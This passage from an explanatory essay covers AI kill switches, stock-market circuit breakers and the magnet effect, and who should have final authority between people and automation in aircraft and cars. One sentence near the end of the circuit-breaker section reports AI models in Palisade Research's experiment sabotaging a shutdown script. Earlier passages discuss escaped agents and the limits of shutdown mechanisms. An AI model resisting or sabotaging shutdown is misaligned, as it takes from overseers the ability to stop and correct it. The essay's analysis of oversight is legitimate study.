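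A legal requirement could also help with incentives. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies have little reason to use a kill switch because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. He said building one for a single site is easy because somebody can unplug a cable, but he called doing the same worldwide "almost impossible".

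One difficulty is that "kill switch" can mean many different things, as researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain in *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). A network operator might block one internet address or disconnect many. A data centre might cut power to one chip or to the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to block that customer's access. If an agent has escaped without the developer's knowledge, several organisations may have to act together, and the developer may not control the equipment the agent is running on.

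Before ordering a shutdown, officials would therefore need to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who can carry out that intervention. They would also need a way to check that it had worked. All of this takes time, so if officials wait until ten people have died, others may die before the order comes.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could require a fresh permission signal every minute to keep running. The authorities could stop the chips by withholding the signal, without having to find each copy of a program. But they would need to install the mechanism in every relevant chip beforehand, and a network failure could shut down chips running harmless programs.

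The law professor Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose any mandate in their Washington Examiner article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A switch would add a new way for a disaster to happen but would not be certain to cause one, so the title overstates the case. As with a destruct command for nuclear missiles, an enemy who gained control of the switch could use it, and the more services depended on the AI, the more damage this would do.

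Even an authorised shutdown could do serious harm. McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations need a plan for losing access to AI models, because a shutdown could disrupt their daily operations around the world. They can already lose access at short notice. In the summer of 2026, US export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

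Suppose a model is running a million agents when the government orders an immediate shutdown, and 1% of the agents are between two steps that depend on each other. The shutdown would leave 10,000 tasks half finished. Some agents may have cancelled a patient's old prescription without ordering the new one, or paid a supplier without recording the payment. Staff would have to find and repair these tasks without the AI that normally does the work.

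The cost of a shutdown also affects when it is worth ordering. If an incident threatens $1 billion of damage and shutting down the whole model would cost its users $250 million, the shutdown is worthwhile only if it has more than a 25% chance of preventing the damage. If blocking one customer instead would cost $1 million, a chance above 0.1% is enough. Officials with a narrow option can therefore act on much weaker evidence, and so probably much earlier. This supports CSET's advice to look for the least disruptive intervention that would work.

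The bill's sponsors also want developers to be able to throttle or suspend a system without fully shutting it down. A developer could refuse new tasks while letting agents finish the ones they had started. If those tasks took up to ten minutes, the system could take ten minutes to stop, but most users would avoid half-finished work. If one of the agents was attacking a power grid, however, the developer would have to stop that agent at once and let the others finish.

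## Trading halts: how an expected stop changes behaviour

A trading halt temporarily stops everyone in a market from trading, whereas a single firm's kill function cancels only that firm's orders. Exchanges usually publish the conditions for a halt, so traders can tell when one is close. Anyone who doesn't want to be stuck holding shares during the halt can sell first, and enough early selling can trigger the halt.

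### Rules set in advance

The United States introduced market-wide trading halts, called circuit breakers, in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell more than 20% on "Black Monday" in October 1987. Regulators hoped a pause would let investors gather information instead of trading in a panic, as the MIT finance professor Hui Chen explains in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

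A later rule pauses trading in one company's shares if their price moves too fast. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) describes both kinds of halt.

| Halt | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | All trading stops for 15 minutes |
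| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Market closes for the day |
| Single-stock price band | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock stops for 5 minutes |

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US companies. Levels 1 and 2 apply only until 3:25 pm, shortly before the market closes. A price band lets a stock move 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the stock, from its average price over the previous five minutes. The band follows the price, but the market-wide thresholds stay fixed all day, so traders always know how much further the index has to fall to trigger a halt.

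Trading halts normally begin automatically when the price crosses a threshold, although exchange officials can also order them. People set the threshold and the length of the pause beforehand because prices can collapse faster than officials could investigate and agree on a response. The halt can then override trading with very little delay. But the rule responds only to the price, so it also stops a market that is falling for good reasons.

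### The five-second pause on 6 May 2010

The most favourable case for a halt is a five-second one during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, reconstructed the afternoon in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their findings.

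Much of the selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, one fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. Longer-term sellers sold about 80,000 in total, while longer-term buyers bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to buy the rest.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's "stop logic" automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop logic is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Traders could submit new orders during the pause. When trading resumed, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew. The E-mini began to recover, followed by a large fund that tracks the same index.

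The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that the pause let traders supply the orders the market needed, "ultimately leading to the market rally". CME had an interest in crediting its own mechanism, and the rally coming after the pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it. The stop logic operates only after an extreme fall, when low prices are also most likely to attract buyers, so a pause could often come just before a recovery even if it had no effect.

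The fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising, so the recovery did not depend on stopping that seller. If the pause helped, it probably did so by giving buyers time to return, though they did not return in full. According to FIA, the gap between the best buying and selling prices soon went back to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before. The pause covered only the E-mini. Buyers of many individual shares were disappearing at about the same time, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

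Traders had little reason to rush ahead of this pause, since few could have predicted it and it lasted only five seconds. But an unexpected pause can still disturb prices. Winkelmann and Yao (2025), in *The Impact of Dynamic Circuit Breakers on Efficient Pricing and Price Discovery*, studied automatic pauses in the E-mini just after economic announcements and found that prices systematically overshot afterwards. A pause may do more harm when traders are trying to agree on a new price in response to real news.

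### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 share index fell 45% in three months the previous summer. A 5% move from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report when the index reached each threshold in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. The middle column adds the 15-minute pause.

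| Date | Falls 5% | Trading resumes | Falls 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 pm | 1:27 pm | 1:33 pm |
| 7 January | 9:42 am | 9:57 am | 9:58 am |

On 7 January the market was open for only about 13 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day. It had been in force for four trading days, and the market had closed early on two of them.

After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points in the index would close the market and prevent investors from selling until the next day. Anyone who wanted to sell that day had a strong reason to do it as soon as trading resumed.

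The yuan was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so investors had reasons to sell under any trading rules. Jian and colleagues' claim that no major economic news explains the falls is therefore doubtful, and the timing alone doesn't show how much the breaker contributed.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes a similar result under an earlier version of the US rule. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the fall reached the next threshold of 550 points, and the market closed early. The market stabilised the next day. Regulators later replaced the point thresholds with wider percentage ones.

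### How a halt can attract prices

A magnet effect occurs when being near the price that triggers a halt makes the market more likely to reach it. In the simplest explanation, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam proposed in 1994, investors who would have spread their sales over the day sell earlier in case a halt stops them from selling later.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show that the effect can arise even among investors who plan ahead calmly. Their model has two groups, optimists and pessimists, who disagree about how much shares will be worth. Optimists hold more shares and borrow to buy some of them. The effect then builds up in four steps:

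1. While the market is open, optimists can sell if the news gets worse. During a halt they can't, and those who have borrowed could lose more than they own.
2. Optimists therefore don't want to hold shares with borrowed money when a halt begins. Pessimists have to take the shares that optimists give up, so the price must fall to what pessimists think they are worth.
3. Optimists foresee this and begin selling before the halt, which lowers the price and brings it closer to the threshold.
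4. Bad news now lowers the price in two ways. It makes the shares less valuable, and it makes a halt more likely, so optimists sell more. The price becomes more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

For example, suppose an index closed at 100 yesterday and the market will close if the index falls to 93. Optimists have 80% of the wealth and think the index is worth 99, while pessimists think it is worth 94. Without the halt rule, the price would be the wealth-weighted average of these estimates, 98. With a halt so close, it might already be down to 96. Then some bad news lowers everyone's estimate by one point. Without the rule, the price would fall one point, from 98 to 97. With the rule, the price falls three points, from 96 to the pessimists' new estimate of 93, and the market closes.

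In the model, the effect is stronger when pessimists have less of the wealth. If they had half of it in this example, the price without a halt would be 96.5, which is closer to their estimate, so the halt would have less effect on the price.

The size of the effect also depends on how far the price is from the threshold, and is greatest at intermediate distances. The rule barely changes the chance of reaching the threshold when the price is far away, and makes little difference when the price is so close that it would almost certainly get there anyway. Regulators who use data from before a breaker existed to estimate how often it will operate may therefore guess too low and set the threshold too tight.

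A breaker still prevents some of the largest daily swings because the market closes, but the model predicts more medium-sized ones. In the basic model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, as it did at China's 7% threshold. A 15-minute halt traps investors for less time, so they should have less reason to sell early.

Even with a magnet effect, a halt can leave investors better off overall. It hurts a retiree who wants to pass the risk of owning shares to someone better able to bear it. But it also limits how much people can lose when they trade on mistaken beliefs and take risks they would avoid if they understood the odds. Chen and colleagues found that the total effect could be positive or negative, depending on which of these kinds of trading matters more.

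### Why studies disagree

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the S&P 500 approached a threshold, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely and volatility increased at an accelerating rate. These results fit the model, but markets tend to be volatile during large falls whether or not a halt is near, so some of this pattern would probably have appeared without a circuit breaker.

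Jian and colleagues compared second-by-second prices of China's CSI 300 futures while the circuit breaker was in force with prices from a control period before it existed. The index had moved far enough in the control period to have triggered a halt. With the breaker in force, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold, whereas distance to the same level made no significant difference in the control period. More traders also wanted to trade immediately when a halt was near, but the supply of orders for them to trade against did not grow significantly.

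However, Jian and colleagues found no magnet effect in two more commonly used measures. As the market neared the threshold, the chance that the next price movement would be downward stayed about the same, and so did volatility once they had removed the jumps. A study that used only these measures would have concluded that China's breaker had no magnet effect. With just four days of data, though, a few minutes of heavy selling could account for much of the result.

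The type of halt may matter as well. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect for limits on individual shares. A price limit rules out trades beyond a certain price, but investors can still sell at the limit if they find a buyer, or raise cash by selling something else. They can do neither during a market-wide halt, so they have more reason to sell before one. Regulators may therefore learn little about circuit breakers from results for individual shares, which make up most of the research because market-wide halts are so rare.

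On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. Bourgaize Murray, in *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*, reports the view that these pauses did little to slow a steep fall in prices.

A halt is more promising when the selling has a temporary cause, such as a faulty program that may be fixed in 15 minutes, than when it has a lasting one, such as a recession. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market hit by a burst of mistaken orders, which then set off stop-loss orders. The halt reduced the price swing because the burst ended while nobody could trade.

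### Halts since 2020

As covid spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt four times in ten days. None of these falls reached the second threshold of 13%, although the index closed about 12% down on 16 March. The first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, three times the gap in China, so when trading resumed after a halt, the US market was much further from the next one.

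March 2020 is also weak evidence of a magnet effect at the first threshold. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market opening, after the index had dropped on overnight news and before investors had much time to sell. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index's fall approached 7%, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. If so, the halts were unnecessary, but they may not have done much harm.

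More recent US falls have stopped short of the threshold. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April 2025, so a market can come within about a percentage point of a halt without being drawn into it. The index's largest fall since then was 4.36% on 5 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026). It also fell 3.7% on 20 November, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026).

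South Korea has had many more halts. Its exchange first uses a "sidecar", a five-minute suspension of program trading, in which computers buy or sell many shares at once. A sell-side sidecar begins when futures on the main share index, the KOSPI, fall at least 5% for one minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). If the index itself falls 8%, a circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes.

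By 30 July 2026, the KOSPI had triggered 43 sidecars that year, compared with 26 in 2008, during the financial crisis. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that industry officials questioned whether sidecars worked, because shares had often kept falling until the circuit breaker operated. On 28 July, for example, the KOSPI opened 5.26% down and triggered a sidecar. By 10:16 am it was down 8.04% and a circuit breaker had stopped trading, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026).

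Critics also say sidecars distort prices and unsettle investors, while the exchange argues that they keep shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares (박, 2026, *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*).

When a circuit breaker follows a sidecar, the sidecar did not necessarily cause it, because the same bad news could have triggered both. Most sidecars were not followed by a breaker. The exchange had used circuit breakers only eight times that year by 29 July, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). These counts may understate how often a sidecar on falling prices precedes a breaker, because the 43 sidecars may include some that the exchange imposed on rising prices.

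Some Korean halts also came too early in the day for much selling to have taken place in anticipation of them. The year's tenth circuit breaker stopped trading at 9:03 am on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, following an overnight fall in US technology shares (The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026)). The Korean pattern does support Chen's advice that thresholds should be wider in markets where prices normally move more. Korea's first market-wide threshold is 8%, compared with 7% in the United States, yet the Korean market reached it repeatedly in a year when the S&P 500's largest falls ended well short of 7%.

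### When people can act before a stop

An expected stop can change behaviour outside markets too, but only if those affected can see it coming, have time to act first and have something to gain by acting. Drivers might speed past a delivery robot before it stops, for example. But airline passengers can't do anything useful before a rejected take-off, even if they suspect one is coming.

A published threshold for shutting down an AI service could have the same effect as a circuit breaker. If the government announced that it would suspend a model once it had caused $100 million in damage, customers might rush to finish their work as losses neared that amount. Someone using the model for fraud might also rush, which could push losses over the threshold sooner. A sudden suspension would give neither group time to rush, but it would leave more of the honest customers' tasks unfinished.

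An AI agent may itself be able to act before a stop. The models that sabotaged the shutdown script in Palisade Research's experiment could do so only because they knew a shutdown was coming and were able to edit the script.

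## Who should have the last word

Final authority determines whose command prevails when a person and an automated system disagree. The two largest airliner manufacturers follow different rules. Boeing (2000) said that pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an aircraft, although the MCAS function on its 737 MAX later worked against pilots. Airbus builds airliners whose computers refuse some of the pilot's commands.

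### The argument for the pilot

Charles Billings, a NASA scientist who had worked with pilots for decades, gave the fullest version of the case for human authority. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, started from the principle that the human operator must be in command. The argument has three premises:

1. Pilots answer for the safety of the flight, so they need the authority to protect it.
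2. Pilots can handle situations the designers did not foresee. They can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and apply old experience to new problems.
3. Pilots can act in time. Billings does not list this separately, but authority is useless to someone who cannot use it before the crash.

In Billings's view, pilots can command an aircraft only if they are involved in flying it and informed about what it is doing, and if the automation behaves predictably. Billings also accepted that automation must do some tasks that are too fast for people, and wrote that designers should not stop pilots from exceeding normal limits "without truly compelling reasons". Airbus could argue that it has such reasons.

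### Does responsibility require control?

US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight and the final authority over it. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, engineering professor Amy Pritchett noted that this applies however much automation is in use, even to a remote pilot.

It would be unfair to blame a pilot for a crash that a computer prevented them from avoiding, but lawmakers could fix that by making the manufacturer responsible for whatever its computer blocks. The unfairness also doesn't show that passengers are safer when pilots can override the computer. If a limit prevents ten crashes and causes one, passengers are better off with it, even though the pilot in that one crash has a legitimate complaint.

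Responsibility matters for how people and machines should share a task. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) set out a debate in which each took a different position. Abbink argued that drivers should keep steering along with the computer while the law holds them responsible for its failures, and that the car can drive alone once a manufacturer takes responsibility.

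### Situations the designers missed

The second premise has good evidence behind it. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the main US pilots' union, describes several failures of foresight:

- In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and skidded on the water. Its computers allowed reverse thrust only when both main wheels carried enough weight, and the crew could not override them. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway.
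- Airbus programmed a monitor on the A300 to reset if the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees a second, assuming that no A300 ever would. One did, and the crew temporarily lost all the cockpit displays.
- The designers of the F-16 fighter did not predict a type of deep stall. The flight computer would not let pilots move the controls far enough to escape from it, so they had to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override.

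These cases show that designers fail to foresee some situations, but pilots may not handle those situations any better. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection, which left the crew with more authority than usual. They pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

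Billings's comparison with computers is also out of date. In 1991 it was reasonable to say that no computer could handle so many unfamiliar conditions in real time. AI can now solve many problems its designers never saw, though a flight computer that enforces fixed limits still cannot detect when a limit is wrong.

### Hard and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Airbus and Boeing both use these computers to protect the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. Airbus mostly uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the protections are working. Boeing uses soft limits, which make the controls heavier and set off warnings, but the pilot can still exceed them by using more force.

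Airbus (2023) says that its flight-envelope protections let pilots use the aircraft's best performance while reducing the risk of losing control or damaging it. In another article, Airbus describes them as a barrier for crews who have lost track of the situation or need to make a sudden manoeuvre. In a training presentation, Airbus (2017) also tells crews that they can always take over from the automation. These positions are compatible because a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly anywhere inside the envelope.

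The dispute is about whether pilots should be able to exceed the limits that flight computers enforce. Airbus limits the lift on the wings to 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, or 2.5 g, although regulations require the structure to withstand about 3.75 g before it fails. Suppose an airliner is diving at an angle of 30 degrees and a constant 150 metres a second. Pulling out takes about 196 metres of height at 2.5 g and 109 metres at 3.75 g. A pilot with 150 metres left would hit the ground if held to the Airbus limit but might survive by exceeding it, probably in a damaged aircraft. Aviation Today (1999) reported pilots making this argument.

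The usual example is a China Airlines 747SP that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft. Billings argues that hard limits would have ruled out recoveries like this, but a hard limit on bank angle might have kept the aircraft from rolling over. Billings also cites a crew who banked a large airliner by 50 degrees to avoid a collision, but that is within the 67 degrees that Airbus's computers normally allow.

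The best comparison comes from the pilots' union, whose team flew simulated emergency climbs to avoid high ground in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. In the Airbus, the pilot pulled the stick all the way back and the computers kept the aircraft within its limits. In the 777, the pilot had to raise the nose quickly and then hold it just short of a stall. Pilots reached their targets sooner and more consistently in the Airbus.

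The union's team still preferred soft limits, in case pilots someday needed performance that the designers had not allowed for. Rogers calls this a subjective judgement. The report's preferred solution is hard limits that the pilot can switch off. A frightened pilot could still switch them off by mistake, but doing so would take a deliberate extra step.

The test is small, but its result is more convincing because it went against the union's preference. It also showed a drawback of distrust. At the time, no US operator followed Airbus's recommended escape procedure of pulling the stick fully back, because none thought it prudent.

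### The collision over Überlingen

TCAS warns airliner crews of possible collisions. When two equipped aircraft are on a collision course, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually carry out these instructions, called resolution advisories, by hand.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in Germany. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the advisories began. All 71 people on board died.

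The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and the automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, and had little time to work out which was right. Controllers usually know more than a crew about surrounding traffic, and the rules on conflicting instructions were unclear. But TCAS had newer information about the two aircraft than the controller, and it was coordinating both manoeuvres. Overriding it also put the 757's crew in danger, because their descent was safe only if the Tupolev climbed.

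Seventeen months earlier, a Japan Airlines crew had also descended on a controller's instruction when TCAS told them to climb. They narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft, and about 100 people were injured. After Überlingen, international rules made clear that pilots should follow the advisory even if a controller says otherwise. A later version of TCAS can also reverse an advisory if one aircraft moves the wrong way.

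Pilots often respond imperfectly to collision advisories even without a contradictory instruction. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports how pilots near Boston responded to advisories to climb. Only 13% climbed as quickly and steeply as TCAS assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

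Some pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to climb, so those 24% were not necessarily mistakes. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and moving in the opposite direction can defeat the other crew's manoeuvre.

Pilots also had early reasons to distrust TCAS. In 1991 Billings reported that a few odd advisories had led some people in aviation to suggest switching the advisories off until the software was fully dependable. Improving TCAS is one way to get more pilots to follow its advisories. Another is to let the autopilot fly them, as Airbus has offered since 2009, while leaving the pilot able to disconnect the autopilot.

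### Authority that changes with the situation

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher on human-machine systems, argued that neither the person nor the machine should always have final authority. His example was an engine failure during take-off. If it happens well before V1, the last speed at which the crew can safely begin to stop, the pilot has time to assess it. If it happens just before V1, a pilot who hesitates loses the chance to stop safely, so a computer may need to make the decision without the pilot's approval.

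This follows the same logic as the decision rule for intervening near a commitment point, and it departs from the third premise only when time is very short. Those moments are hard to define beforehand. An article on SKYbrary discusses whether designers can specify them well enough, and how long the automation should wait before taking over. It must act early enough to help, but acting too soon may interrupt a pilot who already has a solution.

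### Cars that overrule their drivers

De Winter argued in the 2022 debate that cars should overrule drivers in some emergencies. The argument relied on a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which a computer steered around a pedestrian. In one version, the computer disconnected the steering wheel so the driver could not interfere. In two others, the driver and computer turned the wheel together, with strong guidance from the computer in one and weak guidance in the other.

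De Winter then assumed that the computer would steer correctly in 99% of emergencies and steer into a collision in the other 1%. The expected number of collisions per 1,000 emergencies would be 10 with the computer alone, 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Drivers would therefore cause many more collisions by interfering with good steering than they would prevent by correcting bad steering.

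The 99% is an assumption, so these figures don't predict what would happen on real roads. De Winter also says that the computer alone would do better even if it failed in 25% of emergencies. The figures imply that it would do better than strong guidance only if drivers with that guidance also crashed in more than about 86% of the computer's failures. This is possible, because the experiment found that strong guidance could be hard for drivers to resist, but the claim is much less secure than the one for a 99% reliable computer.

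Abbink had evidence for the opposing view from a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which automatic steering failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while those who had left it to the computer ran off it. The two experiments test separate dangers, since a driver can do harm by interfering when the computer is right or by not being involved when it fails.

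Petermeijer suggested that who should have the last word depends on how complicated the situation is. Automatic emergency braking works well because the computer can usually detect an imminent crash, and braking hard is usually the right response. On a busy city street, the computer's assessment may be wrong and the driver may have little time to take over, so de Winter and colleagues conclude that the driver should remain involved.

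UN Regulation 157 already allows a car to overrule its driver in limited circumstances. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. Normally the driver can override the car by steering with enough force or by braking harder than the car does. But the car may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent risk of collision. The regulation counts a risk as imminent if the car could not avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared.

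Suppose a driver looks up from a film and steers towards a lane where a lorry has stopped 60 metres ahead. At 30 metres a second, the car needs 90 metres to stop when braking at that rate, so the rule allows it to refuse the lane change but does not require it to. The rule also depends on the car's sensors. If the driver is swerving to avoid a person the sensors have missed, suppressing the steering could kill that person.

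### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven autonomous-vehicle companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why ignoring such advice is difficult.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

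The car was responding correctly to the school bus until a human agent told it otherwise. The investigation has not yet determined the probable cause, and it is unclear what the agent could see. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Waymo's software had also made mistakes with school buses, and the month before, the company had announced a recall of 3,067 cars to update their software after several such incidents in Austin.

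A car needs evidence to reject advice, but it asks for advice because its own evidence isn't good enough. It should still consider how likely the agent is to be wrong. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the bus is loading, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the agent answers "No", there is still a 32% chance that the bus is loading. Waiting delays the car a little, while driving on could kill a child, so the car should wait or ask a second person.

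The car should still sometimes act on its agents' answers. If it initially puts the chance that the bus is loading at only 50%, the same "No" lowers that chance to 5%. The car should treat a "Yes" differently, because if it wrongly concludes that a bus is loading, it only has to wait.

### A system that acts at the last moment

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. It repeatedly predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

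Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second. It loses about 450 metres pulling out at 5 g. If it needs a second to roll level first, it falls another 177 metres. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 630 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up before then, so the system rarely interrupts someone who is handling the dive well.

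The pilot can override the system, but it mainly helps pilots who can't use that authority. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft began to dive. An instructor in another aircraft called on him to recover, and the system pulled the student's aircraft up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

A count of saves does not measure how often the system activates needlessly or how often pilots wrongly override it. A disoriented pilot who is still conscious could prevent a good recovery. Still, the saves are strong evidence against the third premise, because an unconscious pilot would have died without the system.

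The F-16's system also addresses an objection Rogers raised to a proposal for automatic recoveries in a large Airbus. False terrain warnings had sounded at high altitude when an aircraft's height sensor picked up another aircraft below. An automatic climb might have caused a collision, so Rogers thought it "unconscionable" to leave the pilot without an override. The F-16's pilot can override the system, which compares the aircraft's position with a map instead of relying on a height reading alone.

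### A model of when control should change hands

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) proposes a model for calculating when a person should take control from a machine. It assumes that both have the same goal and that only one controls the system at a time. The person has higher authority, but an attempt to take over without the machine's cooperation succeeds only with probability *p*, while an agreed handover always succeeds.

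Let *D* be the expected saving from having the person in control, *h* the cost to the person of taking over, and *a* the cost to the machine of requesting a handover. An attempted override succeeds with probability *p*, so it saves *pD* − *h* on average. An agreed handover saves *D* − *h* − *a*. Attempting an override is better than leaving the machine alone when *D* is greater than *h*/*p*, and better than an agreed handover when *D* is less than *a*/(1 − *p*). Both conditions can hold only if *p* is greater than the override threshold, *h*/(*h* + *a*).

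In the model's test, *h* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. If *p* is 0.7, overriding is the best choice when *D* is between about 0.43 and 0.67. For a larger saving, an agreed handover is better. If *p* is 0.5, overriding is never the best choice, and the person should either leave the machine in control or arrange a handover.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a target height. Switching by the model's rule scored a total of 40.5 on their cost function, where lower is better, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. Those are reductions of about 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion wrongly gives them as 35% and 47%. A simple rule that gave the person control whenever the drone was far from its target did worst, scoring 55.3, partly because it switched unnecessarily.

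The test used no real people. The drone's whole task lasted three seconds, and the simulated person could take over within a tenth of a second, far faster than real drivers can. The model also assumes the costs and *p* are known and leaves out false information like the agent's answer in Austin. It shows that a failed or unnecessary override has a cost, but an airline or car manufacturer cannot use its numbers to decide who should have the last word.

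### What the two sides disagree about

Billings accepts automation for tasks too fast for people, and Airbus lets pilots take over from its autopilots, so both sides accept that authority can depend on the task. They disagree mainly about how often a person needs to exceed a machine's limit, compared with how often a person would do so by mistake.

Suppose that over many years, pilots with soft limits save two aircraft by exceeding a limit and lose five by exceeding it wrongly. Hard limits would then mean three fewer aircraft lost overall, or three more if the numbers were reversed. We cannot get these numbers from the famous accidents on each side, because people remember dramatic failures and rescues better than routine flights on which a limit worked.

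Comparing the accident rates of Airbus and Boeing wouldn't settle the question either, because their aircraft differ in age, routes and much else besides their limits. It would be more useful to collect flight-recorder data every time a pilot reached a limit in either manufacturer's aircraft, including when nothing bad happened. Investigators could then simulate each event under the other design.

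The same approach would work elsewhere. For TCAS, researchers need to know what pilots could see when they disobeyed an advisory and how close the aircraft came to each other. The Air Force could publish the needless activations of its ground-collision avoidance system along with the saves. Robotaxi companies could report how often remote staff give wrong answers and how often their cars reject good and bad advice. All seven companies have so far refused to say even how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

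Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because people may judge a death more harshly if it was caused by a machine blocking a pilot's command than if it was caused by a pilot's mistake. Petermeijer cites survey research suggesting that people will tolerate self-driving cars only if they are considerably safer than human drivers. In the example of the seven aircraft, hard limits would still be the better choice if people considered a crash caused by a blocked command twice as bad as one caused by a pilot, but not if they considered it three times as bad.

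## Designing an override that is safe to use

Even when everyone agrees who has final authority, a machine can behave unsafely between being overridden and settling down. Engineers have several techniques for making this interval safer, each of which reduces one problem with overriding but adds some risk.

### Starting a handover from matching commands

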